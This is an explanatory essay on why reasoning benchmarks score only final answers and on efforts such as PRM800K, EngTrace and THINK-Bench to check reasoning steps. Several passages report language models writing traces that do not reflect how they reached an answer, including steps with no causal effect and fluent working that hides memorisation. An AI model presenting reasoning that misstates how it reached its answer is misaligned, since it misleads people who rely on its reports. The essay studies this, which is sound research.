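# Correct Answers and Sound Reasoning: Why Benchmarks Lack Reference Steps and What Answer Accuracy Can Show

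## What does a final-answer score record, and what does it leave out?

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to measure how well AI language models reason. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, each with a stored correct answer. A program gives the model every problem, compares its final answers with the stored ones, and reports the share that match. The steps that led to an answer usually don't affect the score, so a model can get credit for a correct answer that rests on bad reasoning.

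A pupil asked to simplify 16/64 strikes out the 6 in each number and writes 1/4. The answer is right, but the rule is wrong because the sixes are digits in different places and 6 is not a factor of either number. On 12/24, the same rule gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists exactly four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators on which the rule works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. If a teacher happened to set these four as a test, the pupil would get full marks, provided the teacher accepted 4/8 instead of 1/2 for the last one.

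Algebra shows how rarely the pupil's rule gives the right answer. If the numerator has digits a and b and the denominator has digits b and c, striking out b gives the right value when (10a + b)/(10b + c) = a/c, which rearranges to c = 10ab/(9a + b). With a = 1 and b = 6, c is 60/15 = 4, which gives 16/64. For most other choices of a and b, the result is not a whole number, so no digit c works. The rule is right on four of the 252 proper fractions of this form with three different non-zero digits, so a pupil who uses it scores 100% on the teacher's test but would score 1.6% on a test of all 252.

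### From problem to score

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how a final-answer test runs on MathArena, a platform the team maintains for testing language models on mathematics. The model receives a problem and an instruction to put its final answer in a box, a formatting command that software can find easily. The model writes its reasoning and then a reply, and software extracts the boxed answer from the reply. If the format is wrong, the model gets one more instruction to restate the answer without reasoning about the problem again, with a warning that boxed answers in the thinking stage do not count.

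To compare answers, MathArena used a parser until August 2026, a program that decides by symbolic algebra whether two expressions are equal. The parser failed more often as the problems got harder, so the team replaced it with an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers. Under the team's published prompt for this check, the judge must not attempt the problem and must reply only "true" or "false". The new judge gave the correct verdict on 99.65% of responses from earlier editions of MathArena's research-level test, so it is close to perfect at this narrow job.

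Some pipelines remove the reasoning even earlier. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of a 2,500-question expert exam called Humanity's Last Exam, uses a language model in a separate step to extract only the final answer from a full solution. The stated purpose is "to reduce evaluation noise", so this step treats the reasoning as noise.

What comes out at the end is answer accuracy:

answer accuracy = (problems on which the final answer matches the reference answer) / (all problems)

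Each problem adds a one or a zero to the score, and nothing else in the model's output counts. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part and 40.7% used it alone. They divide a benchmark into the phenomenon it is supposed to measure, the task and the metric. For GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers, and the metric is exact match. GSM8K is known as a test of reasoning, but its scores are counts of exact matches, and how far they support claims about reasoning is a question of what psychologists call construct validity. Dekoninck and colleagues regard final answers as a strong signal of research-level reasoning, but acknowledge that such questions allow shortcuts and guesses and cannot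 measure the ability to write a complete proof.

### Answers, solutions, labels, traces and computation

People use "the solution" for several different things. The fraction helps to keep them apart.

| Term | What it is | For 16/64 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The stored final answer | 1/4 |
| Reference solution | A worked solution, usually by an expert, stored with the problem | "16 divides both numbers. 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4, so the answer is 1/4." |
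| Reasoning trace, or chain of thought | The intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer | "Strike out both sixes. This leaves 1/4." |
| Step label | A judgement that one particular step is correct or incorrect | "Strike out both sixes": incorrect |
| Computation | Whatever actually produced the answer, in a network or in a head | Perhaps the striking of digits, perhaps the memory of having seen 16/64 before |

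A reference solution shows only one way to solve a problem, so it doesn't label each step of a model's solution as right or wrong. The model may solve the problem correctly in another way, or follow the reference solution's method and make a mistake partway through. Somebody has to read the model's own output and judge its steps. PRM800K is a large public collection of such judgements, covering model solutions to problems from MATH, a competition-mathematics dataset.

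Step labels also depend on a rule about what counts as an error. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had three leading models write numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. For each of the 237 solutions, they recorded whether the final answer was right and, separately, the first step where the model committed to a false claim. Under their rules, trying an approach and dropping it as inadequate is not an error, but misapplying conservation of energy along the way is, even if the detour doesn't affect the answer. A missing proof does not count as a false step, though a strict examiner might well deduct marks for it.

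The trace is less like the computation than it appears, because a network computes with numbers, while the trace is text that it produces along the way and reads back in. The public often does not see even the trace. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models private. After an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, the company released a "rewritten summary" of the chain of thought, prepared by two human experts with the help of another model.

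### Validity and faithfulness

A trace is valid if each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and the steps together establish the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires the steps to be correct under the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Validity is separate from faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer.

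Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, found that the literature most often uses "faithful" in a different sense, to mean logically consistent with the problem and the previous steps, which is close to "valid". Nwadike and colleagues keep the two ideas apart, and the pupil's case shows why that is useful. If the pupil strikes out the sixes and writes "I struck out the sixes", the working is faithful but invalid. If the pupil strikes out the sixes in private, gets 1/4, and then writes "divide top and bottom by 16" because the teacher likes to see a division, the working is valid but unfaithful. A teacher who reads it will give full credit, unaware that the pupil is about to strike out the twos in 12/24 and get the wrong answer. A language model that has memorised the value of 16/64 can produce the same valid but unfaithful working.

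An experimenter can edit a model's working halfway through, unlike a pupil's. If the trace contains the line "64 ÷ 16 = 4", the experimenter can change the 4 to a 3 and let the model continue. If the model then answers 1/3, the answer depended on that line. If it still answers 1/4, Nwadike and colleagues would treat the line as weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. This doesn't prove the trace is unfaithful, since a model that detects the error and recomputes will also answer 1/4.

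Experiments of this general kind have produced mixed results for traces. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the thinking steps of openly available models had minimal causal effect on their answers to benchmark mathematics questions. In work from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University, a model trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct solution. The researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that negative findings, especially those on smaller open models, may not apply to the newest commercial models.

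Sometimes a reader can tell without an experiment that a correct answer did not come from the written reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) includes a case in which a model sets up a completely wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line gives the correct answer, x = 73.

### Four combinations, two marks

Cross the validity of the trace with the result of the match, and four cases appear.

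| | Valid trace | Invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the reference answer | 16/64 = 1/4, by dividing both numbers by 16 | 16/64 = 1/4, by striking out the sixes |
| Answer does not match | A sound metal-fatigue calculation that assumes a limit of 10⁶ cycles, where the reference answer assumes 10⁷ | 12/24 = 1/4, by striking out the twos |

Answer accuracy gives a one to everything in the upper row and a zero to everything in the lower row. The columns disappear.

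A correct answer with an invalid trace is a false positive. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the area of a circle of radius 2. The model uses 2πr, the formula for the circumference, and gets 4π, which is also the result of the correct formula, πr². The paper's benchmark therefore attaches two labels to every solution, one for the outcome and one that is positive only if the derivation is sound and leads to the correct answer.

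A valid trace can fail the match, even though a valid argument cannot establish a false answer, because a failed match shows only that the model's answer differs from the stored one. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions closely and judged the reference answer incorrect or physically defective in 16 of them. The fatigue calculation in the table comes from the same review. Both limits are standard in the field, so a model can reason soundly and still lose the mark by choosing the limit that the reference answer does not use. Notation can also cause a valid trace to fail. In the circle example, a rule-based matcher rejected the model's answer because the model had typed "4pi" instead of 4π, and it would have rejected a flawless derivation that ended the same way. After Yeadon and colleagues corrected the faulty reference answers and dropped the ambiguous questions, all 83 traces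 with a wrong answer contained an error.

The other 154 traces had the right answer, but 24 of them contained errors and 130 did not. Answer accuracy on the set is 65%, and it would be the same however many of those 154 traces contained errors.

Most of the 24 are less serious than the struck sixes. Eight of the errors occurred on an exploratory detour or were repaired by the model, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't affect the requested result. The argument for the answer failed in only two traces. In one of them, the question asked, among other things, whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down" and justified this by saying that an amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but because of the added mass. "False positive" can therefore mean a stray false remark or a failed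 argument, and anyone who counts false positives has to decide which they are counting.

The distinction also applies outside mathematics and physics. *SEABED* (2026), a test of reasoning about Southeast Asian speech recordings, sorts correct answers by whether the stated reasoning has a basis in the audio. Depending on the model, 8.7% to 26.1% of correct answers were lucky guesses, with no such basis.

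*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tested models that could look up missing information before they answered. Each prompt had two possible completions that the model could not tell apart, and an answer that was right for one was wrong for the other, so a model that answered without checking could be right only by luck. Of 64 cases that called for evidence, 21 ended with a confident answer that the available evidence did not support. Eleven of these answers were right and ten were wrong. A final-answer score would have rewarded the eleven, even though all 21 had the same fault.

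Whether the reasoning behind an answer matters depends on what the answer is for. Someone who just wants 16/64 in lowest terms can check 1/4 by multiplying it by 64 to get 16. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes a similar view in Quanta Magazine, where he says it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to discount it because of how they do it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute partly agrees. AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, seems to work even though nobody can spell out the statistical associations it uses. But Mitchell also wants "the right answer for the right reason, so you can trust these things", including in fields where answers are not easy to verify.

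Mitchell's position is stronger when the answer is harder to check by other means. A student who learns to simplify fractions from the example of the struck sixes will get 12/24 wrong. An auditor who has to sign off a valuation needs grounds that a third party could follow, which a correct total does not supply. A researcher who wants to predict how a model will do on new problems needs to know which rule it is using, because the rule that scored 100% on four fractions fails on the other 248. How much the researcher can infer from the score alone depends on how often unsound work happens to reach the right answer.

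## Why do most reasoning benchmarks check only the final answer?

A teacher who marks the working as well as the answer can tell a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by dividing top and bottom by 16 from one who strikes out the sixes. To do the same for a language model, a tester needs a worked solution, a scoring method that uses it, and a judgement on each step the model wrote. Benchmarks differ in which of these they lack, and more of them include worked solutions than their answer-only scoring suggests.

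### Missing solutions, unused solutions and unlabelled steps

Some collections of problems have no written solutions. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier collections when they introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The largest, Ape210K, had 210,000 Chinese primary-school problems and no solutions in words. Dolphin18K had 18,000 problems with only equations or final answers. In well-known exam-style sets such as MMLU and MMMU, only a small fraction of questions come with detailed explanations, according to *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

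Most mathematics benchmarks known for measuring reasoning include written solutions but don't use them in scoring. GSM8K has one for each of its 8,500 problems, and Cobbe and colleagues told the writers to explain their work as fully as possible. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) supplies a full step-by-step solution for each of the 12,500 problems in MATH. Both teams used the solutions to train models but compared only final answers when testing them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that models trained on the solutions scored 10% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on questions and answers alone.

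*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) belongs in the same group. Its questions are multiple-choice or short-answer, which suits automated grading. The contributors also wrote solutions, but Gao and colleagues warn that these are new or crowdsourced, so they may contain mistakes that years of classroom use would have exposed. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems with answers that are hard to guess. The people who wrote its problems also wrote solutions, but most of them are unpublished, and a program checks the final answer.

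Many laboratories test models on the AIME, an American mathematics competition exam. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a list of 15 integers is enough to mark a paper. MATH includes older AIME problems with worked solutions, but a team can test a model on this year's exam before anyone has written solutions for it.

| Benchmark | Written solutions | What the usual score uses |
|---|---|---|
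| Ape210K | None in words | Final answer |
| AQuA-RAT | An explanation for every problem | Chosen option (the original paper also scored the explanation) |
| GSM8K | Yes, by the problem writers | Final number |
| MATH | Yes, for every problem | Boxed answer |
| AIME | Not needed for marking; others publish them later | Integer from 0 to 999 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Yes, by the contributors | Chosen option or short answer |
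| FrontierMath | Yes, mostly unpublished | Final answer, checked by program |

Step labels are scarcer than solutions because nobody can label a model's steps until the model has written them. The stored solution to a MATH problem can be reused for every model, but labels on one model's attempt don't carry over to the next model's.

A stored solution also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contain serious errors, but they based the estimate on whether different workers reached the same answer. That check would have missed a stored solution with a bad step and the right final number.

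### An early attempt to score the working

AQuA-RAT, from 2017, is the exception in the table. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 34,000 multiple-choice problems from websites for exams such as the GMAT. They then paid crowdworkers to write some 70,000 more, each with a written explanation, or rationale. One of the problems concerns two trains running in opposite directions. They pass a man on the platform in 27 and 17 seconds, and they pass each other in 23 seconds. What is the ratio of their speeds? The stored rationale calls the speeds x and y, so the trains are 27x and 17y metres long, and continues:

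(27x + 17y)/(x + y) = 23, so 27x + 17y = 23x + 23y, so 4x = 6y, so x/y = 3/2.

Ling and colleagues wanted models to produce such rationales, so they scored the models in two ways besides checking the chosen option. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigns, on average, to each word of the human rationale. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short runs of words in the model's rationale that also occur in the human one.

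The results show that resemblance to human explanations is a flawed standard, because a model can gain a lot of it without solving any more problems. A conventional model of the time scored 8.57 on BLEU, which measures that resemblance, and chose the right option on 20.8% of the 250 test problems, where blind guessing among five options gives 20%. Letting the model copy words and numbers from the question raised BLEU to 21.3, but accuracy slipped to 20.4%. A further design, which could carry out arithmetic while it wrote, reached 27.2 on BLEU and 36.4% on accuracy, so the two measures can rise together.

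Cobbe and colleagues complain that too many of the dataset's problems follow the same templates and that its written rationales had poor quality control. Another team released a corrected subset, MathQA, but about 30% of it still had inconsistencies. Hendrycks and colleagues formatted the answers in MATH for exact matching to avoid measures such as BLEU.

### Why the answer is easier to grade

A program can match answers. For the train problem, it compares one letter. For MATH, it compares the boxed answers using a few rules: it ignores spaces, allows missing units, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and accepts the factors of a polynomial in either order. Hendrycks and colleagues say that such rules cover nearly all the ways equivalent answers can differ. No comparable list exists for equivalent explanations. Once the reference answers are in place, testing another model takes almost no work beyond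 running it.

The ease of checking final answers affects which questions benchmarks include. Phan and colleagues wanted questions with unambiguous, easily verified solutions, and Gao and colleagues kept only problems with objectively checkable targets. These criteria tend to exclude questions that ask for a proof or an engineering design. The ease of checking has also affected what researchers mean by reasoning. In *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey*, Plaat, Wong and colleagues (2024) explicitly use the ability to solve GSM8K and similar benchmarks as a proxy for reasoning ability, and they found papers to review by searching for those benchmarks.

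A problem usually has many valid solutions, and the final answer is the only part they must all share. For the train problem, many students learn a shortcut. The 23 seconds must be an average of 27 and 17, weighted by the speeds of the trains. It lies 4 away from 27 and 6 away from 17, so the speeds are in the ratio 6 to 4, or 3/2. A teacher can see that this is sound, but a program that checks for the line 27x + 17y = 23x + 23y won't find it, and a grader who marks against the stored rationale may deduct points for leaving out the equation.

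Steps have no natural boundaries either. One GSM8K problem asks how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and 16 people share them equally. The GSM8K solution has three lines: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96/16 = 6 each. Plaat and colleagues print the same problem with a one-line solution, 4 × 2 × 12/16 = 6. A model that makes one multiplication mistake gets one of three steps wrong in the first layout and the only step wrong in the second.

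Testers therefore have to divide the reasoning into steps themselves. Yeadon and colleagues asked their models to number the steps. Others train a model to start a new line for each step, or have a second model split the text afterwards. A figure such as "90% of steps correct" depends on how the text is divided, so it is hard to compare between tests that divide it differently.

Steps after the first error are even harder to score. Suppose a model treats the trains as if they were running in the same direction and divides by x − y instead of x + y. It writes (27x + 17y)/(x − y) = 23, then 4x = −40y, then x/y = −10. The second and third lines each follow from the line before, but both are false for these trains. A marker would count one error when checking whether each line follows from the last, but three when checking whether each line is true. Both methods are reasonable, and the final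 answer is wrong under either, which is another reason to prefer scoring the final answer.

Finally, steps need graders who understand them. Anyone can see that −10 isn't 3/2, but it takes some physics to see that x − y is the wrong relative speed, and most current test questions are much harder. Gao and colleagues recruited 17 people with at least a master's degree, who spent 945 hours on screening, revision and quality checks for a benchmark of 449 problems. That is about two hours for each problem in the final benchmark, not including time spent grading models.

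Experts also make mistakes, even about final answers. *HLE-Verified* cites an announcement by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong. If answers are this hard to get right, a full set of correct steps will be harder. *ProcessBench*, a collection of labelled errors in mathematics, discarded about 30% of its cases even though its annotators had reference solutions.

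Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Language models can now interpret explanations, which BLEU could not, and a team can agree on where each step begins and ends. But better software doesn't remove the variety of valid solutions or the need for expertise, because someone still has to establish that an unfamiliar argument is correct.

### PRM800K: paying people to read the steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, is the best-known attempt to check reasoning steps by hand. The team had a model based on GPT-4 write solutions to MATH problems, one step per line, and paid people to judge each step. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. It had 1,085,590 labels before the team removed quality-control items and labels from unfinished tasks.

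A labeller marks each step as positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct, reasonable and moves towards the solution. A negative step is incorrect or unreasonable. Lightman and colleagues describe neutral in two ways. In the main text, it covers ambiguous cases, such as a step that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the labelling instructions, a neutral step is appropriate, correct and easy to verify, but makes no progress. A subtly misleading step fits the first description better than the second. The neutral mark let the team put off deciding how to treat ambiguous steps, since they could count them as either good or bad at test time.

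In the first phase of the work, labellers compared several alternative next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were bad. They often ended up labelling long, repetitive solutions that made little progress, and this phase produced only about 5% of the data. In the second phase, which produced the rest, the model wrote whole solutions in advance and labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative.

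Stopping at the first mistake avoids the question of how to mark the steps after it, but Lightman and colleagues give other reasons for stopping there. They wanted to compare feedback on steps with feedback on answers alone, and the comparison is simpler if the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Stopping there also reduces the labelling work, since a labeller who has found one mistake knows that the solution is wrong.

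Labellers saw the final answer but not the reference solution, although MATH has one for every problem. Lightman and colleagues withheld the solution so that labellers would not favour one particular path, and showed the answer to help labellers who had misunderstood a problem. To qualify for the main phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of 30 test items. The researchers kept mixing such items into the work to identify labellers whose quality dropped. The 75% threshold suggests that they expected a fair amount of disagreement even on competition problems for school students.

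PRM800K is a good record of where one model went wrong in 2023, but it is a poor sample for estimating how often correct answers rest on bad steps, because the team deliberately chose solutions with wrong answers. After each round, they picked the wrong solutions that their current grading model had rated most highly, since those would be most useful for training it. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions in the whole dataset reach the correct answer, so the share of bad steps in it shouldn't be taken as typical of the model.

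To test models routinely with step labels, people would have to label new solutions for every model. PRM800K has about 11 labels per solution, so grading one new model on the same 12,000 problems at that rate would mean judging roughly 128,000 more steps. A final-answer test would reuse the same 12,000 stored answers. OpenAI used the labels mainly to train process reward models, which score steps automatically, so that people would not have to read every solution.

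### Solutions from instructors

Newer benchmarks are meant to supply reference steps without the need to label every output. CFE-Bench, built by Gao and colleagues, takes problems from university homework and exams, with solutions by the course instructors. Teachers have used and corrected this material over several years, so the solutions are probably more reliable than ones written for a benchmark. The benchmark covers more than 20 subjects, most heavily physics and mathematics.

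Even here, the score depends on final values. For each problem, experts list the name, description and value of every quantity that a correct response must contain. A language model extracts these quantities from the response and compares them with the experts' list. The response counts as correct only if all of them match.

Gao and colleagues chose this method after testing the obvious alternative. They had experts mark the responses of one model, Gemini 3 Flash, to the 305 text-only problems as correct or incorrect, and then compared three automatic methods with the experts:

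| What the judge compares | Agreement with experts | Wrong responses accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Full response with full reference solution | 89.7% | 20.5 |
| Full response with target values only | 96.7% | 8.5 |
| Extracted values with target values | 98.0% | 1.25 |

Most of the improvement came from removing the reference solution. Gao and colleagues suggest that a judge given two long texts may overlook a wrong final result because of many correct intermediate statements, similar wording or fluent prose. This seems similar to the problem with BLEU, although the judge understands text much better. The experts gave each response only a single verdict, so the comparison doesn't show which method is best at finding a bad step behind a right answer. A judge given only extracted values cannot find one at all.

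The instructors' solutions do help diagnose failures. A language model split each solution into small questions with checkable answers, and people reviewed the splits. For problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed, Gao and colleagues then gave it the earlier steps with their answers and asked the next small question. In the text-only set, it answered roughly 80% to 90% of these questions correctly. It could do most of the individual steps when told what to do next, but could not complete the whole solution unaided. One correct intermediate answer sometimes helped nearly as much as a long list of the preceding questions.

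A grader can use an instructor's solution to check the target values and the intermediate steps of work that follows the same method, but not to determine whether a step in a different method is valid.

### Steps computed by program

A program can compute a new worked solution for each problem, so an instructor doesn't have to write them all. For *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) wrote 150 templates for engineering problems, each a short Python program. A template picks realistic values, such as the flow and reaction rate in a chemical reactor, calculates the intermediate quantities and the answer, and prints the question and worked solution. Because the question and solution come from the same calculation, the correct intermediate values, which the team calls milestones, are known exactly.

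An error in a template would recur in every problem it generates, so all three experts had to approve each template, which took six rounds. In the first round, a majority of the experts rejected 15 of 147 templates that a panel of language models had passed.

EngTrace reports the share of milestones that appear in a response, along with the final answer, and recalculates the arithmetic shown. Most of this needs no judge, though a language model checks for milestones that simple matching misses. In the 2026 revision of the paper, the five best of 11 models all scored between 97% and 99% on final answers, and most differences between them were too small to be reliable. Checking the working distinguished them more clearly. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had nearly the same final-answer score, but the arithmetic check flagged at least one wrong calculation in 14.3% of Claude's correct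 answers and 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Claude also showed more calculations, about five per response to DeepSeek's three, so there were more chances to find an error.

The working also shows how much of a problem a model got right even when its final answer is wrong. When the four weakest models answered incorrectly, they still stated 46% to 59% of the milestones, and coincidental matches would account for at most 17.5%. Scoring only the final answer gives zero both to a response that failed at the last multiplication and to one that made no progress.

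Even exact intermediate values let a benchmark check only those values. A valid solution that bypasses a milestone gets no credit for it, so milestone coverage measures how closely a model follows the template's route. A solution can also state a wrong rule and still have the right numbers. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers. The automatic checks caught none of them, and four language models used as judges marked at most about a third as errors. In a separate study, the arithmetic check and a judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in solutions with correct answers.

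The pupil from the first section would do well on such a test. If the milestones for 16/64 were 1 and 4, striking out the sixes would produce both.

### Steps written by models

Templates suit problems that a formula can generate. For existing questions from many sources, it takes less work to ask a strong model for the steps. For *THINK-Bench*, Li, Chang and Wu (2025) took 1,375 questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry from earlier benchmarks, including MMLU and AIME. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a solution to each and extracted 13,311 key steps, nearly ten per question. A key step is supposed to be one that every correct solution must include.

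They then calculate two scores for a model's trace:

recall = (key steps that the trace covers) / (all key steps)

precision = (steps in the trace that match a key step) / (all steps in the trace)

Under these definitions, a correct step that isn't on the list lowers precision just as a false step does. Li, Chang and Wu tried to include every reasonable route, but they acknowledge that they cannot list them all and that a model may be marked down for a sound approach they missed. The train shortcut, for example, could be marked down if nobody had thought to list it.

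In THINK-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reference solutions, judges whether steps match them, and is one of the 11 models tested. THINK-Bench mentions the possible bias from Claude judging itself. Claude's recall was 81.3%, below Qwen3-235B's 85.8%, so any favouritism wasn't enough to put it first. But Claude answered only 94.25% of the questions correctly when tested, and its reference steps for some of the roughly 79 it got wrong may also be flawed. THINK-Bench can show how closely a trace matches Claude's, which is useful for finding padding and omissions, but the lack of a match is weak evidence that a step is invalid.

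Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also ran into the limits of model-written steps with ViSA-Bench, the dataset in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. A model sees coloured maps of a physical quantity such as temperature and has to work out the formula behind them. The problems were easy to produce, and the dataset has 15,000 of them with exact formulas, 500 for each of 30 types of physical situation. Explanations were harder to produce. The team made high-quality "gold" rationales for only 1,500 problems, because each one had to pick out visual clues, check them against the formula and derive the numbers in a coherent order.

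The team tried to cover more of the dataset by having models imitate or rewrite the gold rationales for similar examples. The imitations cited visual clues that weren't there, contradicted themselves and skipped parts of the argument, and the team found these faults hard to filter out. The paper gives no error rate for the imitations. The team had also used language models, mainly GPT-5 and Grok 4, rather than human experts to produce the gold rationales, in a seven-stage process with checks at the end. Since models took part in both the good rationales and the bad ones, the difference lay in the structure and checking around them.

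ViSA-Bench uses its gold rationales to train a model but leaves them out of the score, which compares only the final formula with the true one. The rationales would be an odd standard for judging how a model reasons from a picture. The early stages of the process that produces them use only the maps and a few summary numbers, but the later stages are given the true formula. These later stages select the clues that support the formula and write a derivation that arrives at it. A final check removes any explicit mention of the formula, so the finished text reads as if someone had worked it out from the maps.

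## How does an expert's written solution differ from the thinking behind it?

Like the models that finished ViSA-Bench's rationales, human experts already know the result when they write up a solution. They searched for it first, often trying approaches that failed, and the write-up usually omits that search. A solution that simplifies 16/64 omits hardly anything beyond noticing that 16 divides both numbers, but the solution to a hard olympiad problem may omit most of what made the problem hard.

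### Thoughts that never reach the page

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, express the difference as a formula. A problem in a dataset such as MATH has a question q, solution steps s1, …, sn and an answer a. For hard problems, they argue, whoever wrote the steps went through a longer process:

q → z1 → … → zK → (s1, …, sn, a)

Each z is a thought that the written solution leaves out, such as a failed approach or a small case tried on scrap paper. The steps and the answer are in the same bracket because the writer produces them together, after finishing the thinking. The first written step can therefore depend on an idea that only becomes clear in the last one.

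Xiang and colleagues write down a probability expression for each view of reasoning. The ordinary view of a chain of thought has no hidden z's:

p(a | q) ∝ ∫ p(a | s1, …, sn, q) × [p(s1 | q) × p(s2 | s1, q) × … × p(sn | all earlier steps, q)] dS

For each possible chain of steps, S, the formula multiplies the probability of the first step, given the question, by the probability of the second step, given the question and the first step, and so on to the end of the chain. It then multiplies the result by the probability that the chain leads to the answer a. The integral sign means adding up the results for every possible chain, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

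For hard problems they replace this with:

p(a, s1, …, sn | q) ∝ ∫ p(a, s1, …, sn | z1, …, zK, q) × [p(z1 | q) × p(z2 | z1, q) × … × p(zK | all earlier thoughts, q)] dZ

Here the thoughts come one at a time, each depending on the question and the thoughts before it. The write-up, including the answer, depends on the completed train of thought, Z. The sum runs over every train of thought that could have ended in this write-up. There may be many, and a reader who has only the write-up can't tell which one occurred.

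The second expression doesn't imply that a model can't write a hard solution from left to right, because the probability of any text equals a product of next-word probabilities, whatever process produced the text. But those probabilities can be hard to compute, since predicting the first line of a hard proof can amount to solving the problem. Xiang and colleagues say that textbook solutions to simple problems, such as those in school algebra or basic geometry, do show roughly how people arrive at them.

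They offer this as a theory of why the models of 2024 did well on easier competition problems but struggled with harder ones. Some of their evidence comes from HARP, a benchmark of competition problems. OpenAI's o1 models wrote long traces before answering, while other models wrote solutions about as long as the human ones, and o1's lead generally grew as the problems got harder. That fits the theory, but o1 also differed from the other models in its training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the missing thoughts.

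### The windmill problem

Xiang and colleagues illustrate the theory with a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. It starts with a finite set of at least two points in the plane, no three on one line. A straight line passes through one of the points, the pivot, and turns clockwise about it. When the line meets another point, that point becomes the pivot and the line keeps turning clockwise about it, and this process continues indefinitely. Contestants had to show that the first pivot and the first line can be chosen so that every point becomes the pivot infinitely often.

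The short proof begins by choosing a first line that splits the other points as evenly as possible. The problem doesn't mention an even split, and the choice makes sense only to someone who already knows what happens to the two sides when the pivot changes.

Suppose the line is turning clockwise about P and is about to meet Q. For someone standing at P and looking along the line towards Q, the part in front swings to the right, so Q must have been on the right. Once Q is the pivot, P lies behind it, and the part of the line behind the pivot swings to the left, which leaves P on the right. The right side has lost Q and gained P, and the left side hasn't changed, so each side has as many points as before.

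When the number of points is odd, say 2k + 1, the line can start with k points on each side. It then keeps k on each side however long it turns, except at the instants when it touches two points. For any other point R, some line through R also has k points on each side. As a line through R turns 180 degrees, its two sides swap and the count on each side changes by one at a time, so at some moment the counts must be equal.

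The windmill keeps turning, so at some moment its line will be parallel to this line through R. If the two lines were separate, R would be one of the k points on one side of the windmill's line, and at most the other k − 1 could lie beyond the line through R. But k points lie beyond it, so the two lines must be the same, which makes R the pivot. R becomes the pivot again on every later half turn, and the same argument works for every choice of R. An even number of points needs slightly more care, because the two sides then differ by one point.

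The choice of starting line matters, as a triangle with a fourth point inside it shows. If the line starts at one corner with the other three points on the same side, its other side stays empty, so it rolls around the outside of the triangle forever and never reaches the inner point. Someone who draws this may well start to study the set's outline, called its convex hull. According to Xiang and colleagues, most contestants tried arguments based on the convex hull or on graph theory, without success. Only a handful solved the problem, by experiment and geometric exploration. Xiang and colleagues cite no record of the contestants' attempts, so this account of the search is itself a reconstruction. They also note that the proof is widely available online, with little or no discussion of why the usual approaches fail.

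The printed proof omits a necessary step as well as the search for a solution. It says that the windmill's line and the line through R divide the points in the same way, but it never mentions that the number of points on each side stays the same when the pivot changes. The whole argument depends on this fact, and a reader who knows the problem supplies it without noticing. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) calls such gaps "didactic shortcuts". In one of its examples, an expert's geometry solution relies on an angle being acute without proving that it is.

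A written solution can be shorter than the thinking behind it because the writer has left out both the failed attempts and those steps of the successful argument that a trained reader can fill in. The argument's validity depends on someone being able to supply the missing steps, but not on the failed attempts.

### Finding a proof and justifying it

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, which concerns how a thinker finds a theorem, from the context of justification, which concerns how the thinker presents it to others and whether the reasons support it. He left the study of discovery to psychology. On this view, a proof is no worse for leaving out how its author found it.

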